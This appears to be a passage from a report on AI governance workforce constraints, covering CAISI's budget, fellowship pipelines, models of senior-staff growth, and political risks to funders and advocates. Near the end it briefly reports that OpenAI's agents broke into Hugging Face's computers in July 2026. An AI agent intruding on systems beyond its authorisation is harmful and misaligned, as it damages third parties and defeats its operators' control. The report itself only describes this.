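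The teams probably aren't fully staffed. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from 8 November, mentions departures from the centre. In October, the White House was planning to take three of the centre's senior officials, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In 2025, LawAI had already described the government's AI teams, including the centre, as typically small and overextended.

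The budget is a more likely reason. The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years. If each employee costs $250,000 in salary, benefits and office space, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. Salaries and computing bills could rise until the centre can't afford to replace people who leave, even as its testing work grows.

More money may come, but not quickly. In June, a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would authorize $20 million a year for the centre. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million. Even if the bill became law, Congress would have to provide the money in a separate spending bill. *The Topline* (2026), a newsletter on federal spending from the law firm Steptoe, described budget talks as deadlocked three weeks before a funding deadline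 of 11 December. Until then, a stopgap law keeps the Department of Energy at its 2026 funding level, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The same is probably true of the Commerce Department.

Unsettled leadership may also be holding up hiring. The centre has no permanent director, so the head of NIST is filling in. The White House asked one director to resign within days of his appointment in April, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Horizon reported that some model testing might move to other agencies, such as the National Security Agency. A temporary head who doesn't know which work will stay at the centre has good reason to put off hiring permanent staff.

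On this evidence, the most likely explanation is a tight budget combined with uncertainty about the centre's future. If a donor had trained 20 model testers for CAISSI in late 2026, the centre would have had no ordinary jobs for them. However, the Applied Systems team takes researchers through a National Academies associateship programme, which has application rounds in February and August. A nonprofit could also offer to lend the centre someone at no cost. The notices don't rule that out, but the centre would have to agree, and its jobs are open only to US citizens.

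### Where governments spend more or relax the rules

According to ABC News, Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISI's budget, which works out at roughly $80 million a year. This lets it create many more posts and buy more computing power. But the head of Coefficient Giving included it among the AI safety institutes that he said had trouble keeping staff.

Changing pay rules can take years. In 2014, Congress allowed the US Department of Homeland Security to set up its own hiring and pay system for cybersecurity specialists, but the department didn't launch it until November 2021. A similar reform for AI testers could bring in better candidates in the long run, but a donor shouldn't count on it to fill posts next year.

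Limits on the number of staff can change much faster. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the same department, lost more than a third of its workforce in 2025. In 2026 it waived its usual hiring limits and was then able to hire. By November it had added more than 200 people to critical jobs and expected over 400 more in the coming months, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. Those are White House figures, and 200 new staff replace only about a fifth of the roughly 1,000 who left in the first months of the cuts.

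OPM's Tech Force brings technologists into government for fixed terms, and the White House says it has hired nearly 500 engineers from the private sector. So hundreds of engineers will take federal jobs despite the pay. But these recruits secure government computer systems, and far more people can do that than can test the most advanced AI models.

In September, about 250 of the cybersecurity agency's prospective hires were still waiting for clearances. The agency had found these people and could offer them jobs, so the obstacle to hiring them was vetting.

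## Too few steps between fellowships and senior posts

The cybersecurity agency's 250 prospective hires had specific jobs waiting for them, but people who want to work on AI governance more often start with a fellowship, a paid, fixed-term placement meant to bring someone into the field. There are many fellowships, and they have far more applicants than places. Employers still report a shortage of senior people, those who can run a line of work without close supervision and train others to do it. There seem to be few jobs in between where a former fellow could spend four or five years becoming senior.

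Nobody has counted the jobs between fellowships and senior posts. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes the public information on hiring needs at governance organisations as "close to zero". The evidence that there are too few of these jobs is therefore indirect, and comes mainly from the number of fellows, what they do afterwards, and some interviews with employers.

### How many fellows there are, and where they go

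The review expected technical AI safety fellowships to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, three to four times as many people as McAleese counted in technical safety research a year earlier. Governance programmes are smaller. The review found 15 to 20 of them and guessed that their graduates number in the mid-hundreds each year. The 49 non-technical organisations McAleese counted have about 500 staff, so they would have to roughly double in size every year to hire all the governance graduates. But some people attend more than one programme, and many go to governments, universities or companies that his count leaves out.

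Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants, according to the author's unpublished research. This rate makes entry look harder than it is, because people apply to several programmes. Someone with a 3 per cent chance at each of ten programmes would have about a 26 per cent chance of at least one offer if the decisions were independent (1 − 0.97¹⁰). The decisions aren't independent, because the strongest candidates probably get several offers each, which lowers the odds for everyone else.

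The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a science policy nonprofit, received more than 3,700 applications for its autumn 2026 programme, according to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. Even with 100 places, it would have accepted fewer than 3 per cent of them. But the programme is part-time, lasts five months and pays a $5,000 stipend, according to FAS's *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship*, so people can apply without meaning to leave their jobs. The applications show wide interest in AI policy but give little evidence of how many people could do the work full time, or would want to.

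The odds can be much better for people in the middle of their careers. The Institute for Security and Technology chose 26 people from just over 100 applicants for a programme on AI and nuclear weapons, according to its *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026). The programme was open to working security specialists, which excluded most beginners.

#### What happens afterwards

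Most programmes report that their alumni stay in the field. Horizon says that over 90 per cent of its alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs, in an announcement reproduced in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Founders Pledge, an outside charity evaluator, had earlier found in *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that every fellow who had finished was still in such work, but added that it was too early to judge the programme's effect on careers.

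TechCongress places technologists in congressional offices. By December 2025 it had placed 130 fellows, and 35 of them, or 27 per cent, had become full-time congressional staff, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025). TechCongress says elsewhere that more than two thirds of its fellows stay in the public sector, but that includes jobs outside Congress. Of the five who joined the staff in 2025, two became legislative assistants and the others took adviser or committee posts. Future senior advisers need mid-level jobs like these, and Congress pays for them. But 35 people since 2015 is only about three a year, spread over every technology that Congress deals with.

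*Where do AI safety fellows go*, the widest count, draws on 647 public profiles from nine AI safety and governance fellowships and finds that about 80 per cent of alumni still work in AI safety. The figure is tentative and probably too high. It comes from a quick sorting with AI tools and personal judgement, and the profiles cover only a third to a half of all alumni. A reader pointed out that the dataset has 218 alumni of MATS, the training programme for safety researchers, while MATS itself reports 446, and suspected that people who leave the field stop mentioning the fellowship.

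Someone who is "still in the field" may be on another fellowship. Of the 647 alumni, 11.1 per cent took a further fellowship. The share was 10.2 per cent for GovAI (an AI governance research institute), but about 20 per cent for both ERA (a research fellowship) and the Talos Network (which focuses on placing people in jobs). This could mean that fellows can't find a proper job. It could also be harmless, as another reader argued, since many students do several internships before they graduate. The dataset doesn't record how senior anyone became, so there could be a serious shortage of senior people even with a retention rate of 80 per cent.

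These figures also don't show how many people would have entered the field anyway. The best evidence on this comes from fellowships outside AI. *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) followed 2,141 fellows and unsuccessful finalists from four American public-service programmes. In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than the finalists to hold a government job. The gap shrank over time but was still measurable eight years after the programme began. But 57 per cent of the unsuccessful finalists also worked in government at some point.

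Linos and colleagues compared how each group's employment changed over time, which removes fixed differences between the groups. This comparison can't rule out that the programmes picked people who were about to commit to government anyway. Still, the result suggests that a good fellowship changes some careers for years, and that many of Horizon's alumni would have found policy jobs without its fellowship.

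Expanding the fellowships is fairly easy. Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026) lists staff capacity as the biggest limit on further growth. Horizon had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was training another 35 for 2026. The job paid $90,000 to $110,000 and asked for only a year or two of experience, so a donor could probably help Horizon train more fellows within a year.

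### Why former fellows get stuck

Many fellowships are too short for fellows to advance far in their careers. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, runs a three-month fellowship that pays fellows $15,000 and senior fellows $22,000 for the full term. The Washington programme described in GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* also lasts three months.

John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS Research in late 2025, and heard that three months is often too short even to test whether someone can work independently or does well only under close supervision. Most of the interviews were about technical research, so they are weaker evidence on governance.

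To become senior, a fellow next needs an employer that can offer several years of work. A think tank with a one-year grant can't promise that. If it hires a former fellow two months into the grant, she may be looking for another job by month eight, in case the funder doesn't renew. Her manager also has little reason to spend time training her, because the benefit may go to whoever hires her next. Employers would rather recruit people someone else has trained, but if they all do this, hardly anybody gets trained.

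The work also suffers. A memo that FAS published with its announcement proposes that federally funded research centres check AI models against the government's classified tests, which would cost $30 million to $75 million in the first year. A plan like this usually needs someone to pursue it through the Pentagon and Congress for years, but the fellowship ends in February.

Longer grants would help, and they don't have to cost more. A three-year grant of $1 million a year costs a donor the same as three one-year grants of $1 million, if the donor would have renewed anyway. The donor gives up the chance to stop after a bad first year, though the grant can include a review at that point.

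There are even fewer steps for people who don't want to be researchers. *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* argues that almost all entry programmes are aimed at researchers, although there is broad agreement that research isn't the most neglected career in AI safety.

#### No recognised qualification

People who complete an AI governance fellowship have no credential as widely understood as an accountant's professional qualification. The employers in Teichman's interviews gave most weight to having worked with a candidate or to a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague, ahead of credentials, interviews and publications. Ordinary academic references were nearly useless because professors tend to call all their students brilliant.

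A fellow whose mentor is unknown to the employer has little to show for three months of good work. Some fellows may take another fellowship to work with a better-known mentor. The US government's former Presidential Management Fellows programme, one of four that Linos and colleagues studied, avoided this problem by giving successful candidates a status that every federal agency recognised.

MATS Research suggests that mentors fill in a standard evaluation at the end of each fellowship, rating the fellow's judgement, speed, communication and independence. This would cost almost nothing. It would work best if the same mentors rated many fellows, so that employers could learn how generous each mentor was. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that programmes tell applicants who narrowly miss a place that they met the standard and, with their permission, pass their applications to other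 programmes. This would also cost very little.

#### Only one or two employers

Some specialists have very few places to work. The best-documented case is the engineers at AI companies who build safety measures into commercial models without making the models worse at other tasks. MATS Research found that nobody can study this work from outside the companies. The companies mostly fill these posts with engineers they already employ. A governance organisation that needs such a person can't train one, so it has to persuade somebody to leave a company.

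The risk is different in a narrow governance job because a specialist who loses her post may find no similar work. If the post has a 15 per cent chance of closing each year, because a grant ends or an agency changes its plans, the chance that it closes within four years is 48 per cent (1 − 0.85⁴). With 30 possible employers, she would soon find similar work, but with only one she would have to change subject. If that change costs her $50,000 a year for three years while she learns something new, her expected loss is $22,500 for each year in the job (0.15 × $150,000).

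An employer could pay her $22,500 a year extra to make up for this. Or a donor could promise to pay her $150,000 if the post closes, at the same expected cost. The promise would probably persuade more people, because it pays out when they need the money.

The employer is in a weak position too. It has no competitor to recruit from, and if its specialist leaves, it may need years to train another. Promotion is also slow, because in a team of four, three people are waiting for the leader's job. A donor can pay for a second organisation in the niche, which would give specialists somewhere to move and another leader's job to aim for. But if only five people know the subject, it might split one adequate team into two weak ones until more people have learned the work.

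### How fast the senior group can grow

A simple model shows how these problems add up. Let each senior person train J juniors over four years, let a share C of the juniors become senior, and let a share L of the existing seniors leave. The senior group then grows by this factor:

Growth over four years = 1 − L + J × C

In this example, which uses invented numbers, each senior person trains three juniors over four years, 30 per cent of the juniors become senior and 20 per cent of the seniors leave. The number of senior people therefore grows by a factor of 0.8 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.7 every four years, or about 14 per cent a year. A field with 100 senior people would have 170 after four years and 289 after eight. This is much slower than the 50 per cent a year in the earlier example about managers, where one junior in eight was ready for promotion each year and nobody left.

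The 100 senior people can train 300 people over four years, or 75 a year. If 400 people finish a governance fellowship each year, fewer than one in five can get a training place. If that number doubled to 800, fewer than one in ten could, and the senior group would still grow at 14 per cent. Governments, universities and companies also train people, so the real odds are better, but once senior people have as many trainees as they can handle, more fellowships don't make the senior group grow faster.

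| Change | Calculation | Growth over four years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 + 3 × 0.30 | 1.70 | 14% |
| Only 10 per cent of seniors leave | 0.9 + 3 × 0.30 | 1.80 | 16% |
| 45 per cent of juniors become senior | 0.8 + 3 × 0.45 | 2.15 | 21% |
| Each senior trains four juniors equally well | 0.8 + 4 × 0.30 | 2.00 | 19% |
| Each trains five, but only 15 per cent become senior | 0.8 + 5 × 0.15 | 1.55 | 12% |
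| Each trains only two | 0.8 + 2 × 0.30 | 1.40 | 9% |
| 20 experienced outsiders join for every 100 seniors | 0.8 + 3 × 0.30 + 0.2 | 1.90 | 17% |

Higher pay mainly affects how many senior people leave. Giving 100 of them an extra $50,000 a year would cost $20 million over four years. If this halved departures, the field would keep ten more people, at $2 million each. People who leave for a company may still do useful work. One alumna featured in ERA's *Alumni outcomes* went from ERA's fellowship to a research post at GovAI and then to AI governance at Microsoft. She may still be contributing to the field, even if she is no longer available to train junior staff at an organisation that hoped she would.

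Paying for mid-level jobs looks like better value. Raising the share of juniors who become senior from 30 to 45 per cent means 45 more senior people. If each needed two more years in a post costing $150,000 a year, that would cost $300,000 per person, or $13.5 million in total. Some of the money would go to people who would have become senior anyway, or who never do. Even if that were true of half the people funded, each extra senior person would cost $600,000.

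Money can also give senior people more time to teach, by paying for someone else to handle budgets and reports to funders. This helps only up to a point because, according to MATS Research, the quality of supervision drops when one person takes on too many juniors. In the table, a senior person who trains five juniors badly adds fewer new seniors than one who trains three properly.

Money does least to shorten the four years of training. A legislative adviser learns by watching bills fail and trying again, and a Congress lasts two years, so four years covers only two full attempts. AI tools could speed up some of the learning, but they could also remove the work that juniors learn from. The employers Teichman interviewed expect to need fewer juniors for technical tasks within two to five years. They said experienced engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while beginners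 often accept it. If governance employers reach the same view and each senior person trains two juniors instead of three, growth falls to 9 per cent a year.

Recruiting outsiders is the quickest of these changes, because experienced people could begin training others within a year or so. Retraining 20 of them would cost $6 million at the $300,000 per person used in the earlier example. But this works only if employers are willing to hire them.

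### Do employers turn suitable people away?

Many experienced applicants think employers are unwilling to hire them and are partly to blame for the shortage of senior people. They complain that posts go to people the employer already knows. Recruiters look for a familiar fellowship or the field's own vocabulary, and have trouble judging 15 years of experience in a ministry or a large charity. Hiring can take months and include long work tests, often followed by a rejection with no explanation. Several people in the field told one public health worker, who had spent most of a career of more than 20 years in government, that former government employees were too rigid for AI work. These applicants generally believe they could learn what they need about AI safety in weeks or months, whereas their judgement took many years to acquire.

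Some of what employers say supports them. In Teichman's few governance interviews, the main gap was policy knowledge combined with direct experience of government. A retired official has this experience. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* stated that there were "close to no pools" of experienced fieldbuilders outside the AI safety community. When a reader questioned this, the author replied that such people exist but are hard to find, partly because their job titles probably don't mention fieldbuilding. Another reader was not persuaded, and pointed to the tens of thousands of organisers in movements such as environmentalism, labour and voter registration. If that reader is right, recruiters could find more candidates by searching more widely.

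Experienced people sometimes get fellowships. Yvette Bourcicot, a senior fellow listed in IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, was a senior US Army official and helped write the Defense Department's first rules for AI-enabled weapons. Horizon has added a senior level for people with about 12 years of experience, which pays $190,000 or more a year, according to Binghamton University. That salary is much easier for a mid-career professional to accept than $22,000 for three months, which is less than half of what someone on $200,000 a year would earn in that time. But these examples don't show how many equally good applicants were rejected.

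#### The employers' answer

Employers reply that experience isn't enough, because they also want people who understand the field and share its aims. An AI governance grantmaker told the review's author that funders hiring for grantmaking jobs usually have to choose between a committed beginner and an experienced outsider, and that the outsiders haven't always worked out. The grantmaker argued that commitment and initiative don't depend on experience, so it is usually better to hire a young person and give them time to learn.

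In other governance jobs, shared aims matter most where the work is hard to check. An adviser negotiating over a bill may have to decide within an hour which clause to give up. Someone who thinks catastrophic risk is far-fetched may give up the clause on it first, and the employer might never find out that another deal was available. Shared aims matter much less for a finance director, whose work anyone with the right training can audit. Employers could test for shared aims by giving candidates a draft bill and asking what they would trade away. They would learn more from this than from checking whether candidates had attended the right events.

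The grantmaker also argued that years of political advocacy teach less than people think, because advocates rarely find out whether a policy reduced the risk and often disagree about what worked. That is probably true of long-term effects, but it counts just as much against young recruits, who would be learning from the same poor feedback. Advocates also get quick feedback on some political skills. For example, a lobbyist finds out within weeks whether a committee accepted an amendment. According to the review, the grantmaker had also entered the profession early, and so had a personal reason to think that doing so works.

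#### How both sides can be right

Teichman's interviews suggest another reason for caution. Employers with few supervisors can't afford a bad hire. A cautious employer should take a candidate only if

p × G > (1 − p) × B

where p is the chance that the person does well, G is what a good hire adds, and B is what a bad one costs, mostly in supervisors' time. If B is three times G, the employer has to be more than 75 per cent sure.

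A former fellow with a reference from a trusted colleague might have an 80 per cent chance of doing well. A stranger with a long career in government might seem to have only a 60 per cent chance, because nobody the employer knows has worked with them. The employer hires the former fellow and turns down every such stranger, even though six in ten of them would have done well. So a real shortage of supervisors can lead employers to reject many suitable people.

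A funder can change either side of this calculation. If it paid for an experienced outside supervisor and covered the cost of ending an appointment that failed, B might fall to equal G. The employer would then need to be only 50 per cent sure, and would hire the stranger.

Work trials raise the employer's confidence in a candidate. Some employers told MATS Research that they would like four-week trials, which could be used to assess four to five times as many people as current fellowships. At an annual salary of $150,000, each trial would cost about $11,500. However, the mid-career officials employers say they lack can rarely take four weeks off if they have a job and children, so a paid project on evenings and weekends might suit them better.

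#### Evidence that would settle it

The simplest evidence would be hiring records. For each senior post, an employer could publish how long it stayed empty, how many applicants met the written requirements, and how many of those it rejected for lack of context or shared aims. If posts stay empty for six months despite 20 applicants who meet the requirements, screening is the likely cause, unless the written requirements leave out something essential. If at most one applicant meets them, the shortage is real. Two teams could also mark the same applications separately, with names and referees removed. If their shortlists barely overlapped, many outcomes would depend on luck.

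Another test would measure how long outsiders take to learn the field. An employer could hire ten experienced people with no background in AI safety and record when each could work without close supervision. Applicants predict this would take weeks or a few months, but the review's author needed a full-time, six-month fellowship with a mentor. TechCongress offers some encouragement, though it works in the opposite direction, teaching technologists about politics. Khan reports in *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* that many fellows arrive with no government experience and that congressional offices have been eager to take people with unusual backgrounds.

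A lottery would be the strongest test. A fellowship could fill most of its places as usual and choose the rest at random from applicants it would otherwise have narrowly rejected. Two years later, supervisors who didn't know which group each person came from would rate their work. If the two groups did equally well, the programme had been rejecting suitable people. With 30 people in each group and success rates of around half, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 25 percentage points. With 100 in each group, that falls to about 14 points. A single governance fellowship is probably too small to provide 100 lottery places, but 20 fellowships could do so by setting aside five each.

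## Reputational and political risk

An experienced official who accepts a donor-funded AI fellowship takes a risk that the stipend doesn't reflect. A newspaper may later describe her as part of a billionaire's influence campaign, and a future minister may appoint someone less controversial instead. She bears this risk herself, while the public benefits from her work. If, hypothetically, she had a 5 per cent chance of losing a later post worth $400,000 in pay, her expected loss would be $20,000. A higher salary could cover that, but many people value their reputation at more than the pay it brings.

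The candidate, the organisation hiring her and its funder face different risks. The organisation may lose its meetings with the officials it advises, and the funder may be investigated or blamed for something a grantee did. Any of the three can stop a project that the other two want. If each independently has a 20 per cent chance of backing out, the project goes ahead only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

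### The 2023 reporting on congressional fellows

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was paying, through Horizon, for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Each of the Senate majority leader's three main allies on AI legislation had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Other outlets covered the story within a week. Fortune (2023) described the funder's influence as covert, and Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, linked most of the city's new AI think tanks to effective altruism.

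Critics quoted by Politico saw a conflict of interest. Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million, and Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI governance grants, sat on Anthropic's board. Senators were considering licences for companies that build advanced AI. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought only a few companies could meet the licensing requirements, so the rules would protect those companies from competition. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest.

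Critics also worried that Congress would neglect the harm existing AI systems were already causing. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought legislators might act on AI only once before losing interest, and he feared they would never address that harm if they dealt with catastrophic risk first.

These objections are serious even for someone who thinks AI could be catastrophic. Moskovitz was not elected, but his money helped determine which experts were present when senators' staff discussed a bill. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobby group paying for foreign policy staff through a foundation that looked independent. He wanted full disclosure of where fellows come from.

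Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme did not screen applicants for their views on long-term risk or send fellows to particular offices. But in a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, although it also promised ideological diversity. Its spokesman argued that strict rules would cost the largest AI companies most, which other experts disputed. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his Anthropic shares into philanthropy. That answers the charge that he wanted to enrich himself, but it doesn't reduce his influence over policy.

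The coverage seems to have done little lasting damage to Horizon, which kept growing. One senator's office did stress that its fellow had little to do with AI policy, and another wouldn't say whether its fellow was working on licensing. Outsiders can't see how many offices quietly declined a fellow or how many good candidates decided not to apply.

Politico reported that Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND think tank, emailed a licensing proposal and asked the recipients to keep it and his name off the public internet. He said he had shared the proposal with about 40 congressional staff. RAND said it wasn't final. Sending ideas to congressional staff is ordinary policy work, but asking for secrecy makes it look like a plot, which he could easily have avoided.

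### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

On 19 August 2025, a man knocked on Tyler Johnston's door with legal papers from OpenAI. Johnston is the founder and only employee of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI to stop it from becoming a for-profit business, and the company suspected that Musk was behind some of its other critics. OpenAI demanded the name of every Midas Project donor, with dates and amounts, and any documents about OpenAI's structure, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025).

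OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). One was Encode, a group with three staff that had worked on SB 53, California's AI safety law. OpenAI asked Encode for documents about the bill and how it might affect OpenAI. It also asked the Midas Project for its communications with journalists and lawmakers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

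OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, said the company was looking for conflicts of interest and ties to competitors. Encode had filed a brief opposing OpenAI's restructuring in the Musk case, so the company had some reason to ask who funded Encode. A litigator quoted in *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* also thought the subpoenas could be sincere. But a question about Musk's donations would have been much narrower, and papers about SB 53 seem unlikely to reveal much about them. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, doubted that the requests were relevant to the lawsuit. A judge who had let OpenAI investigate Musk's plans was reconsidering that decision after seeing how much the company had requested.

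The nonprofits avoided the worst outcome. Johnston did not have to hand over everything, at least at first, and free legal help saved Encode thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. *OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, as saying that Encode filed an objection and never heard back. SB 53 became law anyway, and the Musk case went to trial on 27 April 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026).

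The subpoenas still did harm. The Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 the year before, so a $50,000 legal bill would have used up more than two thirds of its income. When Johnston tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer refused, and at least one cited the dispute. Calvin, who also received a personal subpoena, called that time the most stressful period of his professional life.

People who never received a subpoena may also have become more cautious. A donor who reads that OpenAI asked for donors' names and the amounts they gave may give to a hospital instead, and a founder may choose a subject that companies are unlikely to contest. Even within OpenAI, Joshua Achiam, who led its mission alignment team, said he was objecting publicly to the subpoenas "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career".

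### Industry money in elections

AI companies' backers can also put pressure on legislators. A super PAC called Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Super PACs are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future's backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In November 2025, it chose its first target, Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety bill, the RAISE Act.

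An adviser can give a legislator a well-drafted bill but can't protect her from $2 million of hostile advertising. If that advertising leads other legislators to drop their own AI bills, the adviser will have fewer people to advise, even though a donor can still pay the adviser's salary. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, which criticises large technology companies, told Field that OpenAI was copying older companies' use of lawyers, donations, super PACs and lobbyists.

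### Investigations of nonprofits and their funders

President Trump's memorandum *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (White House, 25 September 2025) ordered terrorism task forces to investigate the funders, officers and employees of organisations that help people commit political violence. It also told the Internal Revenue Service to make sure that no tax-exempt organisation finances political violence "directly or indirectly", and to refer any that do to the Justice Department.

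The main danger to AI funders from the presidential memorandum on countering domestic terrorism is its vagueness. Morgan Lewis' *Presidential Memorandum on Countering Domestic Terrorism* (2025) describes it as focusing particularly on nonprofits and financial networks, but the memorandum doesn't say what counts as indirect financing. It lists anti-capitalism among the views it links to political violence, and it tells investigators to prioritize politically motivated acts, including trespass and civil disorder. It doesn't mention AI, name any charity or change tax law.

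If a foundation gives $100,000 to a protest group, and some of the group's members later block the entrance to an AI company's data centre, the foundation probably hasn't broken any law. But answering investigators could cost more than the grant, and the foundation's board might decide never to fund protest groups again.

In a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026) on 2 September, two Democratic senators wrote that IRS criminal investigators were working with the FBI to examine nonprofits. They also cited a *New York Post* report that Treasury officials were planning to revoke the tax-exempt status of left-leaning groups, possibly including George Soros's Open Society Foundations, and wanted much of this done before the November elections. Rep. Doggett's office (2026) wrote in another letter that the same report mentioned audits and demands for back taxes, and complained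 that the IRS had left sixteen earlier questions unanswered for more than four months. Both letters come from the administration's opponents, and the account of the plan rests on one newspaper. Earlier in the year, the head of the IRS told the Senate that the president's attacks on his critics had no influence on the agency.

None of the groups named in these letters works mainly on catastrophic risks from AI. The closest case is a letter of 21 July 2026, published by Rep. Gooden's office (2026), in which six members of the House of Representatives asked the Justice Department to investigate foreign-linked groups trying to influence American AI policy. They were mainly concerned about opposition to data centres, but also asked whether groups campaigning on export controls should register as foreign agents. A think tank that meets Chinese researchers privately to discuss how to verify an agreement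 might find such an inquiry especially awkward, and it can't do that work without those meetings.

A letter from one member of Congress has no legal force. ICNL (2025), which studies nonprofit law, explains that organisations often answer a committee chair's letter anyway, because the chair can follow it with a subpoena. In 2026, the House Oversight Committee followed a letter to the Sixteen Thirty Fund, a large funder of left-leaning causes, with a subpoena. Writing in a personal capacity, MacArthur Foundation general counsel Mintz (2026) describes threats to foundations that fund work the administration sees as contrary to its policies.

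It is unclear whether AI governance counts as such work. Moskovitz has given heavily to Democratic campaigns, which may make some Republicans distrust the groups he funds. But the issue has support in both parties. Two of the three senators in Politico's account were Republicans, and Republican Josh Hawley co-wrote the licensing plan. A funder who looks partisan could lead Republicans to avoid the issue.

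### When one funder supports most of the field

According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, Coefficient Giving has directed about $7 billion since 2014, nearly all of it from Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Some organisations depend on it almost completely. Politico reported that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University received $55 million from it before opening in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. A single article about the funder therefore raised doubts about Georgetown, RAND, Horizon and several others on the same day, although they have separate staff and sometimes disagree.

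If 40 organisations each have their own donor, and each donor has a 5 per cent chance of withdrawing in a given year because of a scandal or an investigation, an average of two organisations lose their funding each year. The other 38 can hire some of the people who lose their jobs. If all 40 share one donor, the average loss is still two a year, but there is a 5 per cent chance each year that all 40 lose their funding at once, and then none of them can hire the others' staff.

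Large grants increase this dependence. Coefficient Giving has made most of its catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million in 2026. It has also shortened its approval process, so a typical grant needs active sign-off from only one person besides the grantmaker. Recipients get their money sooner, but fewer people have a chance to notice a political problem before the grant goes out.

In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, the funder asked new donors to pay for the organisations, and whole areas of work, that its main donor, Good Ventures, "is not well-positioned to support". Even an excellent application in one of those areas may fail. It's unclear from the wording how much of this is about reputation, and some could reflect the donors' limited time. Campaigners for more political spending on AI safety blame reputation, and say large funders are especially wary of work that opposes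 particular companies.

Such caution can make sense for the funder. Some of its grantees need AI companies to give them access to unreleased models, and a company angry about a hostile campaign might refuse. But the campaign may then go unfunded, because, as Muehlhauser wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, money from other sources is scarcer than money from Coefficient Giving.

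That scarcity also limits how much of the main funder's money a careful organisation can use. For example, a think tank might decide that no donor should provide more than half its budget. If it can raise only $400,000 elsewhere, it can accept only $400,000 of a $2 million offer from Coefficient Giving, and a larger offer would not help. Its budget is then $800,000 instead of $2.4 million. An extra $100,000 from a new donor would raise that budget by $200,000, because the think tank could then accept another $100,000 from Coefficient Giving.

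### Whether 2026 made the work safer

In 2023, Venkatasubramanian called catastrophic AI risk "speculative science fiction". In 2026, employees of AI companies signed an open letter about the dangers of AI, and some company leaders called for slower development. Warnings from the people who build the systems are harder to dismiss as science fiction, so a young researcher now risks less ridicule by working on catastrophic risk.

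OpenAI also became more willing to let some outsiders in. In July, its agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to TNW, OpenAI then let Redwood Research's chief scientist and two METR researchers investigate on its premises for six days. By November, it had agreed to embedded assessors. This was a large change from the previous autumn, when it was sending subpoenas to nonprofits. However, the people it invited were mostly technical researchers, while most of the subpoenaed groups were campaigning on laws or the company's structure. The change is therefore weaker evidence of how OpenAI would treat its next political critic.

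Some Republican officials also began investigating AI companies. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August over the Hugging Face attack, after joining other states in a letter to the company (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). Faegre Drinker reported in May that Florida's attorney general had opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI. An AI specialist could now advise a Republican state official on these cases, which might protect her from accusations of partisanship.

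The White House was less predictable. It pushed out the testing centre's new director in April, but later ordered the creation of a pool of outside AI experts. Anyone joining the pool would have to consider the director's removal and the possibility that the next administration could change course again during their career.

On balance, the risk probably fell in 2026 for technical researchers and for people just entering the field. There is much less reason to think it fell for funders, since the reported plans against nonprofits date from August. An administration can take AI risks seriously and still distrust charities that rely on a wealthy donor from the other party.

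### What money can and can't protect

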